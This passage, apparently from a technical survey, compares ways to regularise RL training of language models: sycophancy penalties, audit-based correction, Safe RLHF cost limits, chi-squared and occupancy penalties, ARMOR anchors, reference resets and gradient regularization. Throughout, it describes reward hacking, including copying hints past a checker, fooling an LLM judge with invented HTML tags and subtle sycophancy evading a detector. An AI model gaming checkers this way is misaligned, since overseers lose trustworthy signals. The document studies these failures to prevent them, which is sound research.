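This correction also restores only the total rate of sycophancy, bringing it from 88% back to 20%. Of the sycophantic responses, 99.6% are now the kind that earned a reward of 5, compared with 1% under the reference model. If that kind is unusually persuasive flattery, the harm could be greater than under the reference model even though the rate is the same.

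### One penalty for all prompts

Calculating a separate λ for each prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also propose a single λ for all prompts with a false premise, chosen so that agreement does not rise on average.

This weaker condition allows agreement to become more common on some prompts. Suppose agreement earns 0.5 more reward than correction on half the prompts and 0.5 less on the other half, with a reference agreement rate of 20% and β = 0.5. A shared penalty of about 0.15 keeps the average agreement rate at 20%, but the rate rises to 34% on the prompts where agreement earns more and falls to 6% on the others.

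Shapira and colleagues derived both versions but did not train a model with either. They measured reward gaps and checked whether the gaps predicted how behaviour changed. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted an agreement score from the reward and found less sycophancy under best-of-N selection. That result supports penalising agreement in general, but whether the smallest correction preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder penalty remains untested.

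### Correcting training with audits

A detector can look for sycophancy because sycophancy can be described, but an accepted error may have no identifying feature other than being wrong. Moya and colleagues propose labelling a sample of accepted responses as correct or wrong and using the labels to change the direction of training. Their impossibility result shows that selective control cannot be guaranteed without outside information, which the labels supply.

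They call the method projected audit correction. Each update works as follows:

1. Sample responses and let the checker score them. Choose some of the accepted responses at random, and have an auditor label each one correct or wrong.
2. Estimate h, the gradient of the probability of an accepted error. Each audited error contributes the gradient of its log-probability, divided by the chance that it was audited. If the auditor sees a quarter of accepted responses, each error found counts four times, which makes up on average for the ones missed.
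3. Estimate g, the gradient of the acceptance rate, from the checker's rewards.
4. Remove the part of h that lies along g:

h⊥ = h − ( g · h / ‖g‖² ) g

5. Update the parameters in the direction g − λh⊥, where λ sets the strength of the correction.

The projection in step 4 matters because correct and wrong responses often share features, such as good formatting, so a change that suppresses errors may also suppress correct responses. Moving against h⊥ leaves the acceptance rate unchanged to first order. Since every accepted response is either correct or an error, any probability removed from errors must then go to correct responses.

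For example, suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradient of the probability of a correct response is (2, 1) and that of an error is (2, −1). Raising the first parameter makes both more likely, while raising the second shifts probability from errors to correct responses. Then g = (4, 0), h = (2, −1) and h⊥ = (0, −1). Moving against h would lower the probability of an error at a rate of 5, but would also lower that of a correct response at a rate of 3. Moving against h⊥ would lower the probability of an error and raise that of a correct response, both at a rate of 1.

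The correction also has to be strong enough. In this example, the reward gradient alone raises errors at a rate of 8, so with λ = 1 they still grow at a rate of 7. They fall only if λ is greater than 8.

### What the guarantee requires

Theorem 5.1 states when the corrected update gives selective control. It assumes exact gradients, accurate labels and a checker that never rejects a correct response, and adds these conditions:

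- **Regularity.** The group probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, and correct responses and errors both keep a positive probability.
- **Coverage.** The audits cover every error that the policy can produce during the period considered.
- **Strength.** The correction must outweigh the pressure from the reward. If λ‖h⊥‖² is greater than h · g, the probability of errors falls and that of correct responses rises.

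A bound over the whole period needs a stronger condition: ‖h⊥‖²/p must always be at least κq, where p is the acceptance rate, q is the share of errors among accepted responses, and κ is a positive constant. If the reward pushes up the log odds of an error relative to a correct response at a rate of at most D, then at time t

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) · q(0) + ( D/(4λκ) ) · (1 − e^(−λκt))

The effect of the initial errors fades, but constant pressure from the reward can leave some errors behind. With D = 1 and λκ = 5, for example, the bound on their share approaches 5%.

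The method cannot work if h lies entirely along g, because any small change that lowers errors then also lowers acceptance. If, contrary to the assumption, the checker rejects some correct responses, training could make those responses rarer, and total correctness could fall even as accepted errors decline.

Full coverage is sufficient but not necessary, since a sample of errors can be enough if suppressing them also suppresses the rest. In a small simulation with a neural policy, Moya and colleagues audited a fixed set of responses throughout training. Errors remained common when the set was small and almost disappeared when it was large enough. Random audits can expose errors that a fixed set would always miss, because every accepted response has some chance of inspection.

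### The digit-replacement experiment

Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B with the earlier digit-replacement task. The checker in that task reads only the last two digits, and copying a hint earns the full reward for a wrong answer. Each of the 20 rounds used two prompts, with eight responses to each. The table gives percentages on test prompts, averaged over five seeds.

| Training | Accepted responses audited | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
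|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | – | 69.5 | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| GRPO | none | 99.4 | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| Projected correction | all | 98.9 | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| Projected correction | half | 99.1 | 93.9 | 5.2 |
| Projected correction | a quarter | 99.5 | 95.2 | 4.4 |
| Unprojected correction | all | 99.7 | 98.4 | 1.2 |
| Unprojected correction | half | 99.1 | 97.2 | 1.9 |
| Unprojected correction | a quarter | 99.5 | 96.1 | 3.4 |

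The checker accepted responses from every trained model at almost the same rate, so its score could not have distinguished the worst model from the best. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses took an average of 72 labels per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them.

The projection made training faster but did not improve the final result. With full auditing, the projected version was 85% correct after five rounds, compared with 66% for the unprojected version. By the end, the unprojected version was slightly ahead at every level of auditing, though the differences could be noise.

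This makes sense because subtracting h from g leaves the gradient of the probability of a correct response. An unprojected correction with λ = 1 therefore amounts to giving errors a reward of 0, as an accurate checker would. Moya and colleagues did not test that simpler use of the labels separately.

They also made each correction at least as large as the optimiser's own step. The correction could act even when every response to a prompt earned the same reward, so GRPO had nothing to learn from. That probably helped late in training, when the checker accepted nearly every response.

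The labels in this experiment were always right and took almost no effort to produce, because a short program could compute the full answer. For real code or research tasks, audits would need people or stricter tests, which can be slow and inaccurate. The runs also had no KL penalty, so they do not show how the separate term and the penalty would work together.

### Limiting average harm with a cost model

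For harm in general, developers have trained a detector from human judgements and let the training process set λ. *Safe RLHF* (2023) introduced this approach for language models. It trains a reward model on people's judgements of which response is more helpful, and a separate cost model on their judgements of which is more harmful. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the resulting problem as

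maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to E[ c(x, y) ] ≤ τ

where c is the cost and τ is the highest average cost allowed. In practice, training subtracts λ · c from the reward, raises λ while the average cost is above the limit, and lowers λ when it is below. The developer chooses how much harm to allow instead of guessing what weight will achieve it.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) compared Safe RLHF with PPO trained on the helpfulness reward alone. Safe RLHF's responses beat the starting model's on harmlessness 76.5% of the time, against 60.7% for reward-only training. They also won more often on helpfulness, 79.4% against 72.5%, so the added term did not reduce helpfulness in this test. The paper's own method, which infers the cost differently, had a higher win rate on harmlessness, at 82.1%.

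A limit on the average cost is weaker than a limit on the cost of each response. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that keeping every response below a threshold is too hard with neural networks, so methods of this kind constrain the expected cost. If nine in ten responses cost −1 and the tenth costs 5, the average is −0.4, which meets a limit of zero.

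Safe RLHF also does not formally guarantee that the trained model will meet even the average limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) replaces the limit with one that must hold with high probability. A model that meets a limit at the end may have broken it during training, which matters if it interacts with real users or systems while it learns. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires every policy used in training to satisfy the constraints.

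### A limit enforced by a biased detector

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, brought this approach to GRPO and found two ways in which it can fail. He trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that reads text and images, with a KL coefficient of 0.02. The rate of harmful help on harmful requests and the rate of refusal on harmless ones each had a limit of 10%. A frozen 4-billion-parameter model estimated both rates by scoring the responses. After each step, the multiplier for each limit changed by

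0.5 · (measured rate − limit)

and stayed between 0 and 10.

The scorer ranked responses well but greatly overestimated refusals. On harmless training prompts, its average refusal probability was 18%, while the labelled rate was 2%. With a bias of 16 points, the measured rate could fall to 10% only if the true rate were −6%. The multiplier therefore kept rising and penalised refusals that hardly existed. This penalty worked against the limit on harm, since declining a harmful request is also a refusal.

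Han shows that if the multiplier settles between its lowest and highest values, the true rate of harm equals the limit minus the detector's bias. With a 10% limit, a detector that understates harm by 5 points would therefore allow a true rate of 15%. If the detector understates harm by more, the measured rate could be within the limit from the start, which would switch the penalty off.

The other failure occurred because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. On a harmful prompt, the base reward was 1 − s, where s is the harm score, and the penalty subtracted a further λs. The standard deviation of the total, 1 − (1 + λ)s, is proportional to 1 + λ, so dividing by it cancels λ. The multiplier λ rose above 3 with no benefit, and harm ended at 10.2%, compared with 8.9% under GRPO without limits.

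Han corrected the scorer's bias by using labelled training responses to convert its outputs into accurate rates. About 200 labels for each kind of judgement reduced the bias to roughly one point. He standardised the base reward and the penalty separately before combining them to preserve the multiplier's effect. The table shows percentages averaged over three seeds, with harm measured on 1,037 held-out adversarial prompts and refusals on 100 harmless questions that look risky.

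| Training | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no limits | 8.9 | 1.3 |
| Limits, raw scorer | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| Limits, corrected scorer | 4.8 | 4.0 |

All three versions used the harm score in the base reward, so the gain came from enforcing the limit correctly. On HADES, a benchmark of attacks hidden in images that was not used in training, harm fell from 28.9% to 12.8%. The model refused a few more borderline questions, but it refused at most 2% of a broader set of 400 harmless queries.

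The limit still does not determine the rate of harm on new prompts. With a calibrated scorer, limits of 20%, 10% and 5% led to harm rates of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5% on held-out prompts. Stricter limits gave lower rates, but the rate under the 5% limit exceeded it.

### When training exploits the detector

Han's correction works for a detector whose average is wrong. It would not help much with a detector that consistently misses one kind of harm, because training can shift the model towards that kind.

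Sycophancy is an obvious candidate for a separate term. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a developer could use a language-model judge, a small trained classifier or a probe on the model's activations to detect agreement. They warn that a response can endorse a belief through selective framing, which is hard to tell from neutrality. They also warn that optimising against any detector may exploit its systematic errors.

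Suppose 15% of the reference model's responses agree openly with a false claim, 5% agree subtly and 80% correct it. Either kind of agreement earns 0.5 more reward than a correction. A detector flags only open agreement, and each flagged response loses 0.5 reward.

| | Open agreement | Subtle agreement | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 15% | 5% | 80% |
| β = 0.5 | 14% | 13% | 74% |
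| β = 0.1 | 2% | 89% | 10% |

At β = 0.1, the sycophancy rate measured by the detector would fall from 15% to 2%, while the true rate would rise from 20% to 90%. Raising λ would only make open agreement rarer. Raising β to 0.5 does help, because the true rate then rises only to 26%. This is a good reason to keep a KL penalty alongside the targeted term, although a larger β also slows useful learning.

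The detector can also penalise good behaviour. The sycophancy penalty should apply only when the user is wrong, so applying it correctly requires knowing which premises are false. Suppose the user is right, the reference model agrees 80% of the time, and agreeing earns 0.5 more reward than disagreeing. At β = 0.5, ordinary RLHF would raise agreement to 92%, but a penalty applied by mistake would keep it at 80%.

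An audit has the same problem if the auditor misses the same errors as the checker. An auditor who also read only the last two digits would have labelled every copied hint correct, so the correction would have had no effect.

### Harms that nobody named

Even a perfect detector affects only the behaviour it detects. Suppose the reference model corrects a false claim 70% of the time, agrees with it 10%, and evades the question 20%. Agreement and evasion each earn 0.5 more reward than correction. The table shows the ideal optimum at β = 0.1, with and without the smallest correction for sycophancy.

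| | Correction | Agreement | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 1.5% | 33% | 66% |
| With the agreement penalty | 2% | 10% | 88% |

The penalty brings agreement back to 10%, but nearly all the probability it removes goes to evasion. This happens because the penalty makes the smallest change that reduces agreement to that level, which keeps the proportions among the other responses as RLHF left them, and RLHF already favoured evasion over correction.

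Useful qualities can also decline if no term preserves them. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) used a safety judge's probability as the reward for GRPO. In two runs with a Llama model, the success rate of harmful requests fell to 4% and 15%, but every checkpoint tested was less helpful than the original model. Adding a helpfulness term made the Llama models more helpful than the original, with win rates of 59% and 53%. The Qwen models remained less helpful even with this term.

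A developer can add more terms for harms such as toxicity, deception and privacy violations, but each term needs its own detector and its own limit or weight. These terms can only cover harms that people have already thought of.

Audits depend less on such a list, because an auditor can recognise an error that nobody predicted. But Moya and colleagues' audits check only whether a response is correct. If a program gave the right output but also sent the user's data to someone else, an auditor who checked only its output would label it correct, and the correction could then make such programs more likely.

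## Would a different distance or reference model help?

A penalty for moving away from a reference model can measure change badly, for example by adding little when a very rare response becomes common. Separately, it can fail to distinguish good changes from bad ones. Researchers have tried other distances, reversed the order of the two models in the KL divergence, and updated the reference model during training. Several of these designs beat the usual penalty in experiments, mostly because they measure change better. They still can't distinguish good changes from bad ones on their own, because that requires information that no distance contains.

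### What the alternative distances share

Most of the proposed replacements are f-divergences. Let z be the policy's probability of a response divided by the reference model's. An f-divergence averages f(z) over the reference model's responses, where f is a convex function that equals zero at z = 1. The KL divergence uses f(z) = z · log z. For a smooth f that keeps every probability above zero, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, give a condition that the ideal optimum satisfies:

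r(x, y) = β · f′(z) + C(x)

C(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, and f′ rises with z. Two responses with equal rewards therefore have equal z, so correct responses and accepted errors keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model. The choice of f affects only how fast z grows with the reward. Moya and colleagues' impossibility result applies more broadly, to any distance that training code can calculate without knowing which responses are correct.

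### The chi-squared divergence

The chi-squared divergence is the average of z over the policy's own responses, minus 1. If a behaviour's probability goes from p to q and nothing else changes, it equals

χ² = (q − p)² / [ p(1 − p) ]

The table compares it with the KL divergence when a behaviour rises to 50%.

| Starting probability | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 | 1.8 |
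| 1% | 1.61 | 24 |
| 0.01% | 3.9 | 2,500 |
| one in a million | 6.2 | 250,000 |

Between the first row and the last, the KL divergence grows twelvefold and the chi-squared divergence about 140,000-fold. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes the KL penalty on a response as growing linearly with the log-ratio, log z, and the chi-squared penalty as growing exponentially. The two divergences differ little when a response disappears. If its probability falls from 10% to zero, each rises by about 0.11.

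Under a KL penalty, a rare exploit can become common with only a small reduction in the objective. A chi-squared penalty corrects this weakness, but it also heavily penalizes making a rare discovery common. For example, if the reference model finds a proof once in a million attempts and the trained model finds it in half of its attempts, the chi-squared penalty lowers the objective by 10,000 at β = 0.04.

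### Why a reward model's errors call for it

Huang, Zhan and colleagues had a theoretical reason to prefer the chi-squared divergence. A reward model trained on the reference model's responses is accurate on average over those responses. It can still be badly wrong about a response that appears once in a thousand attempts, because such a rare error barely affects the average. A policy that gives that response half the time makes the error count 500 times as much. The chi-squared divergence measures this amplification, and the reward model's average error under the policy grows at most in proportion to √(1 + χ²).

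χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing log z with z + log z, where z is a response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. This corresponds to adding half the chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a KL penalty alone lets a response become up to 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference model. The combined penalty limits the increase to a factor of about 9.

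They illustrate the benefit with four possible responses. In one version, the reference model gives a familiar response 50% of the time, each of two rare responses 5% of the time, and a worthless response 40% of the time. The familiar response is worth 0.5, one rare response is worth 1, and the other is worth 0. Neither rare response appears in the preference data, so the reward model has no data to distinguish them.

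The table gives the average true reward at β = 0.1, calculated from the formulas for the ideal optimum. The reference model scores 0.30.

| Penalty | The reward model guesses wrong | The reward model guesses right |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Chi-squared plus KL | 0.36 | 0.62 |

With the KL penalty, the policy gives the reward model's top-scoring response 94% of the time. With the combined penalty, it gives that response 26% of the time and mostly gives the familiar one instead. This caution is sensible when nobody knows whether the reward model is right, but the penalty suppresses the best response exactly as much as the worthless one.

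The same thing happens on the earlier prompt with 10% correct responses, 10% accepted errors and 80% rejected responses. When errors get a reward of 1.5 and correct responses get 1, the share of correct responses peaks at about 33% under the combined penalty, compared with 21% under KL. When the rewards are swapped, 29% of responses are still errors under the combined penalty at β = 0.1, compared with 1% under KL.

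χPO also comes with a guarantee. Given enough preference data, its policy does nearly as well as any policy that the reference model's responses cover well. The proof assumes that the network can represent the ideal optimum and that people's preferences follow the usual log-odds model. Choosing the best β also requires knowing how well the data covers the policy one hopes to match.

### Penalising where actions lead

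Laidlaw and colleagues changed both the penalty's formula and what it compares. The usual penalty compares the actions two policies would choose in the same situation. For an agent that acts many times, small changes in its actions can add up to a very different outcome. Suppose each step carries a 1% chance of an irreversible mistake, and training raises that chance to 2%. This adds about 0.004 nats of KL per step, but the chance of making the mistake within 50 steps rises from 39% to 64%.

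Their penalty compares occupancy measures, the distributions of states and actions that the policies reach. Nobody can calculate these directly for a complicated environment, so the team trained a separate discriminator network to tell the trained policy's experience from that of a fixed base policy, the reference model. The discriminator's output estimates the log-ratio of the two occupancy measures for each state and action, and training subtracts a penalty based on this estimate from the reward.

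They also prove a lower bound on improvement. Let r be the correlation, over the base policy's behaviour, between the reward used in training (the proxy) and the true reward. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]

If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward has improved. Penalties that compare only actions cannot give this guarantee. For nearly any such penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which the penalised objective rises while the true reward falls below the base policy's.

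Calculating the bound requires the correlation r, which a developer can estimate only with some knowledge of the true reward. The bound also covers only the average true reward, so individual behaviours can still get worse. On the earlier prompt, where correct responses and accepted errors earn equal rewards, r is 0.67. If training raises each group from 10% to 50% of responses, the bound guarantees that at least 33% of responses are correct, which is an improvement, but errors have become five times as common.

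Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments where optimising the proxy alone makes the true reward collapse:

- **Traffic control.** Automated cars earn reward for high average speed, and the true aim is short commutes. Without a penalty, the cars block a motorway on-ramp so that traffic already on the motorway moves freely.
- **Pandemic policy.** The agent sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
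- **Glucose control.** The agent gives insulin to simulated patients, and the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of health.
- **RLHF.** A small reward model supplies the proxy, and a larger one stands in for the true reward.
- **Tomato watering.** In a simple grid world, a robot can stand in a sprinkler, from where every plant looks watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, with figures for traffic and glucose in thousands. Higher is better.

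| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
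| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse. Comparing states instead of actions made the larger difference, especially for glucose, where neither penalty on actions improved on the base policy. Replacing KL with chi-squared usually brought a smaller gain, and in RLHF the gap was within the variation between seeds. Each figure is for the coefficient that gave the highest true reward among those the team tried. A developer who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose the coefficient this way, although chi-squared penalties tended to work over a wider range of coefficients.

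The RLHF column has gaps because the two kinds of penalty are identical when a model writes one response to one prompt. They can differ for an agent that uses tools or talks with a person, because the environment's replies also affect which states the agent reaches. A penalty on states would penalize an agent that often ends up with administrator access, even if each step towards it looked ordinary. But it would also penalize an agent that often ends up with a working program where the base policy usually failed.

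### Reversing the order of the two models

The KL divergence depends on which model comes first. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π₀), is called "reverse KL" and mainly penalises responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The other order, KL(π₀ ‖ π), is called "forward KL". It averages over the reference model's responses and is large when the policy has stopped producing responses that are likely under the reference model.

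| Change | Usual order, KL(π ‖ π₀) | Reversed order, KL(π₀ ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|
| One-in-a-million response rises to 50% | 6.2 | 0.69 |
| 10% response falls to one in a million | 0.11 | 1.06 |

The reversed order therefore suits a developer who worries about lost skills. The pretraining term that OpenAI added to InstructGPT has a similar effect, since it rewards the policy for keeping probability on ordinary text. But the reversed order does little to discourage a rare exploit from becoming common. It also makes the reference model's bad habits harder to remove. If the 10% response in the table is sycophantic, removing it adds ten times as much divergence as in the usual order.

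In *ARMOR*, Huang and colleagues measured the KL divergence in both directions in the mathematics run described earlier. Values of β up to 0.1 only delayed the fall in the validation score, while β = 1 prevented both decline and improvement. Raising β greatly reduced the divergence in the usual direction but reduced it much less in the reverse direction.

They conclude that the policy was narrowing to a few shortcut patterns that the reference model also used, and abandoning other methods that worked on new problems. The usual KL penalty for this narrowing is bounded. If the policy narrows from ten equally likely solutions to one, the penalty rises by log 10, or 2.3 nats. If the two models are swapped in the KL formula, the penalty grows without limit as the probabilities of the other nine solutions approach zero.

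### Anchor samples

*ARMOR* replaces the KL penalty with examples from the reference model. For each prompt, the current policy generates all but one of the responses in a GRPO-style group. The reference model generates the remaining one, called the anchor, and *ARMOR* keeps it only if the checker accepts it. Every group then contains a successful solution from the reference model, so training keeps reinforcing that model's ways of solving problems.

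The other part of *ARMOR* changes the clipping rule that limits each update. It replaces the policy's probability with a mixture, α · π + (1 − α) · π₀, in both halves of the ratio that clipping restricts. The upper limit on a token's new probability becomes

(1 + ε) · π_old + ε · (1 − α)/α · π₀

where π_old is its probability under the policy that generated the samples and ε is the clipping threshold. Suppose a token has a probability of 1% under that policy and 40% under the reference model. With ε = 0.2 and α = 0.8, ordinary clipping allows a rise to 1.2%, and the mixture allows 3.2%. The policy can therefore quickly recover a good choice that it has nearly lost. The lower limit loosens in the same way, which lets training suppress a wrong choice that the reference model favours.

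Huang and colleagues continued training from the best checkpoint of each ordinary run. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on three sets of competition problems rose from 40.6% to 45.8%, and on Qwen3-8B-Base it rose from 45.6% to 54.3%. Scores on general science and knowledge tests rose too. With a different RL algorithm, the gain in mathematics was only 1.7 points and the general scores fell slightly. Accuracy eventually collapsed when they removed the anchors. When they kept the anchors but used ordinary clipping, it stayed stable but lower than with the full method.

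Anchors separate some good behaviour from bad, because only responses the checker accepts can become anchors. That information comes from the checker, so an error it accepts can become an anchor too. On the prompt where correct responses and accepted errors are equally common, half of the anchors would be errors, and training would preserve them along with the correct responses. Huang and colleagues used mathematics problems with known answers, where the checker should rarely accept an error.

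### Moving the reference model

Another approach keeps the KL penalty but updates the reference model during training. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) did this for DPO and two related methods in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*. Their "hard" update copies the current policy into the reference model after a set number of steps, and their "soft" update mixes in a fraction of the policy's parameters at every step. They argue that moving away from the starting model is not harmful in itself if quality improves. On AlpacaEval 2, a Llama 3 model's win rate rose from 18.2% with ordinary DPO to 27.7% with hard updates.

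*ProRL* (2025) applied hard updates, or resets, of the reference model to RL for reasoning. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, *ProRL* reset the reference model when the reward stopped improving, to keep the KL term from outweighing the reward.

In theory, resets should do nothing that a smaller β could not. If each stage reaches its ideal optimum, it multiplies the previous policy's probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales. After k stages, the result is

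π_k ∝ π₀ · exp( k · r/β )

which is the optimum for a single run with coefficient β/k and the original reference model.

In their paper on gradient regularization, Ackermann and colleagues tested whether this holds in practice. They used a learned reward model to train models to summarise Reddit posts, and a larger reward model to judge true quality. They reset the reference model every 200 steps. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the judge preferred to a reference summary.

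| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 17.8 | 25.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| GRPO, fixed reference model | 62.2 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 82.5 |
| GRPO, resets | 78.1 | 76.4 | 70.2 | 82.0 |

No fixed β tested on the 1B model did as well as resets. The falling β mentioned earlier didn't either, although each of its stages had the same ideal optimum as the matching stage with resets. Runs with and without resets reached similar scores on the training reward, but the judge scored the reset runs much higher, so the advantage must come from the path of training. Updating the reference model for DPO made little difference in these tests, in contrast to Gorbatovski and colleagues' results.

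### When the reference model absorbs a harmful shift

Resets also remove the limit on total change. In the earlier prompt, accepted errors earn 1.5 and correct responses earn 1. Training with β = 1 and a fixed reference model raises errors from 10% to 29%, where they stay. With a reset after each stage, errors reach 57% after two stages, 76% after three and 99% after ten. No stage moves the policy more than about 0.21 nats from its current reference model, so a developer who watched only that number would see nothing unusual, even though the final policy is 2.3 nats from the original.

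The penalty then makes the errors harder to remove. Suppose the developer repairs the checker so that errors get no reward. One stage of training from the original reference model would give 23% correct responses and 9% errors. One stage from the reference model that has absorbed the errors would raise correct responses only from 0.7% to 1.8%, and correct responses would take five stages to become as common as errors. Further resets would at least let the repair continue, because each stage would start from a slightly better reference model.

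Some experimental evidence supports moving the reference model. Gorbatovski and colleagues rated models' responses to 150 provocative prompts on helpfulness, harmlessness and other qualities. At the same divergence from the starting model, models trained with an updated reference scored higher than those trained with a fixed one. In *ARMOR*, periodically resetting the reference model led to higher accuracy than keeping it fixed. When Huang and colleagues penalized KL divergence from the original base model, performance quickly deteriorated.

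Other results show that timing matters. When Gorbatovski and colleagues mixed 80% of the policy into the reference model at every step, the resulting summaries lost to ordinary DPO's in 75% of comparisons and won in only 19%. A reference model that follows the policy so closely hardly restrains it. *ARMOR* also includes a run that used a checkpoint whose accuracy had already collapsed as both the starting policy and the reference model. Accuracy recovered, but it peaked well below that of the run that started from the best checkpoint. Of these results, this is the closest to a case where the reference model has absorbed a bad change, and it suggests that the damage is lasting but not permanent.

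In that run, the model lost mathematical accuracy, and an accurate checker kept penalising its errors. A harmful habit that the reward favours would not be penalised in this way. A more direct test would introduce such a habit before a reset and measure how much further training it takes to remove. Keeping the original model as a second, fixed reference for comparison would also show the total drift, although a large drift could still be an improvement.

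### Penalising the reward's gradient

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the success of resets to the shape of the reward. Within each stage, the size of the reward's gradient first jumped and then shrank, and as it shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses. They infer that long stages lead the policy to flat regions, where small changes to the policy hardly affect its reward, and that rewards are more trustworthy there.

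Their alternative, gradient regularization, aims for flat regions directly and needs no reference model. It maximises

R(π) − γ · ‖∇R(π)‖²

where R is the average reward, ∇R is its gradient with respect to the model's parameters and γ sets the strength. Each update calculates the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, and calculates the gradient again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients shows how to adjust the update to favour flatter regions.

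The first three rows below give win rates on general instructions, as judged by GPT-4.1-Nano. The rest give accuracy on GSM8K, where the correctness reward comes from either a rule-based check or a small language model.

| Task and model | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5B | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Instructions, 1.5B | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Instructions, 3B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
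| GSM8K, rules, 0.5B | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, rules, 1.5B | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| GSM8K, model as judge, 0.5B | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| GSM8K, model as judge, 1.5B | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The language-model judge was given the right answer, but policies trained without a penalty learned to exploit it with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Gradient regularization prevented most of this. The mathematics comparison slightly favours gradient regularization, because the team tried two learning rates for it and for unpenalised training but did not tune β. When they repeated the instruction experiment with three reward models, resets did slightly better with the most accurate one.

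Unlike a distance, this method is based on a guess about where the reward is wrong. The theory behind the guess assumes that similar responses have similar true rewards, so if the proxy reward changes sharply between two similar responses, at least part of that change must be an error. This assumption may not hold in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. The proof also assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise and a smooth proxy reward, whereas language models choose discrete tokens.

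Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the reward can be both flat and wrong in a region, in which case their method could encourage reward hacking. They did not see this in their experiments, but accepted errors could produce it. In Moya and colleagues' digit-replacement task, a policy that always copied the hint would have a perfectly flat reward, because every wrong answer would earn full reward. Moya and colleagues' simulation used the same penalty on the squared gradient, and whether it helped depended on which accepted responses were errors.
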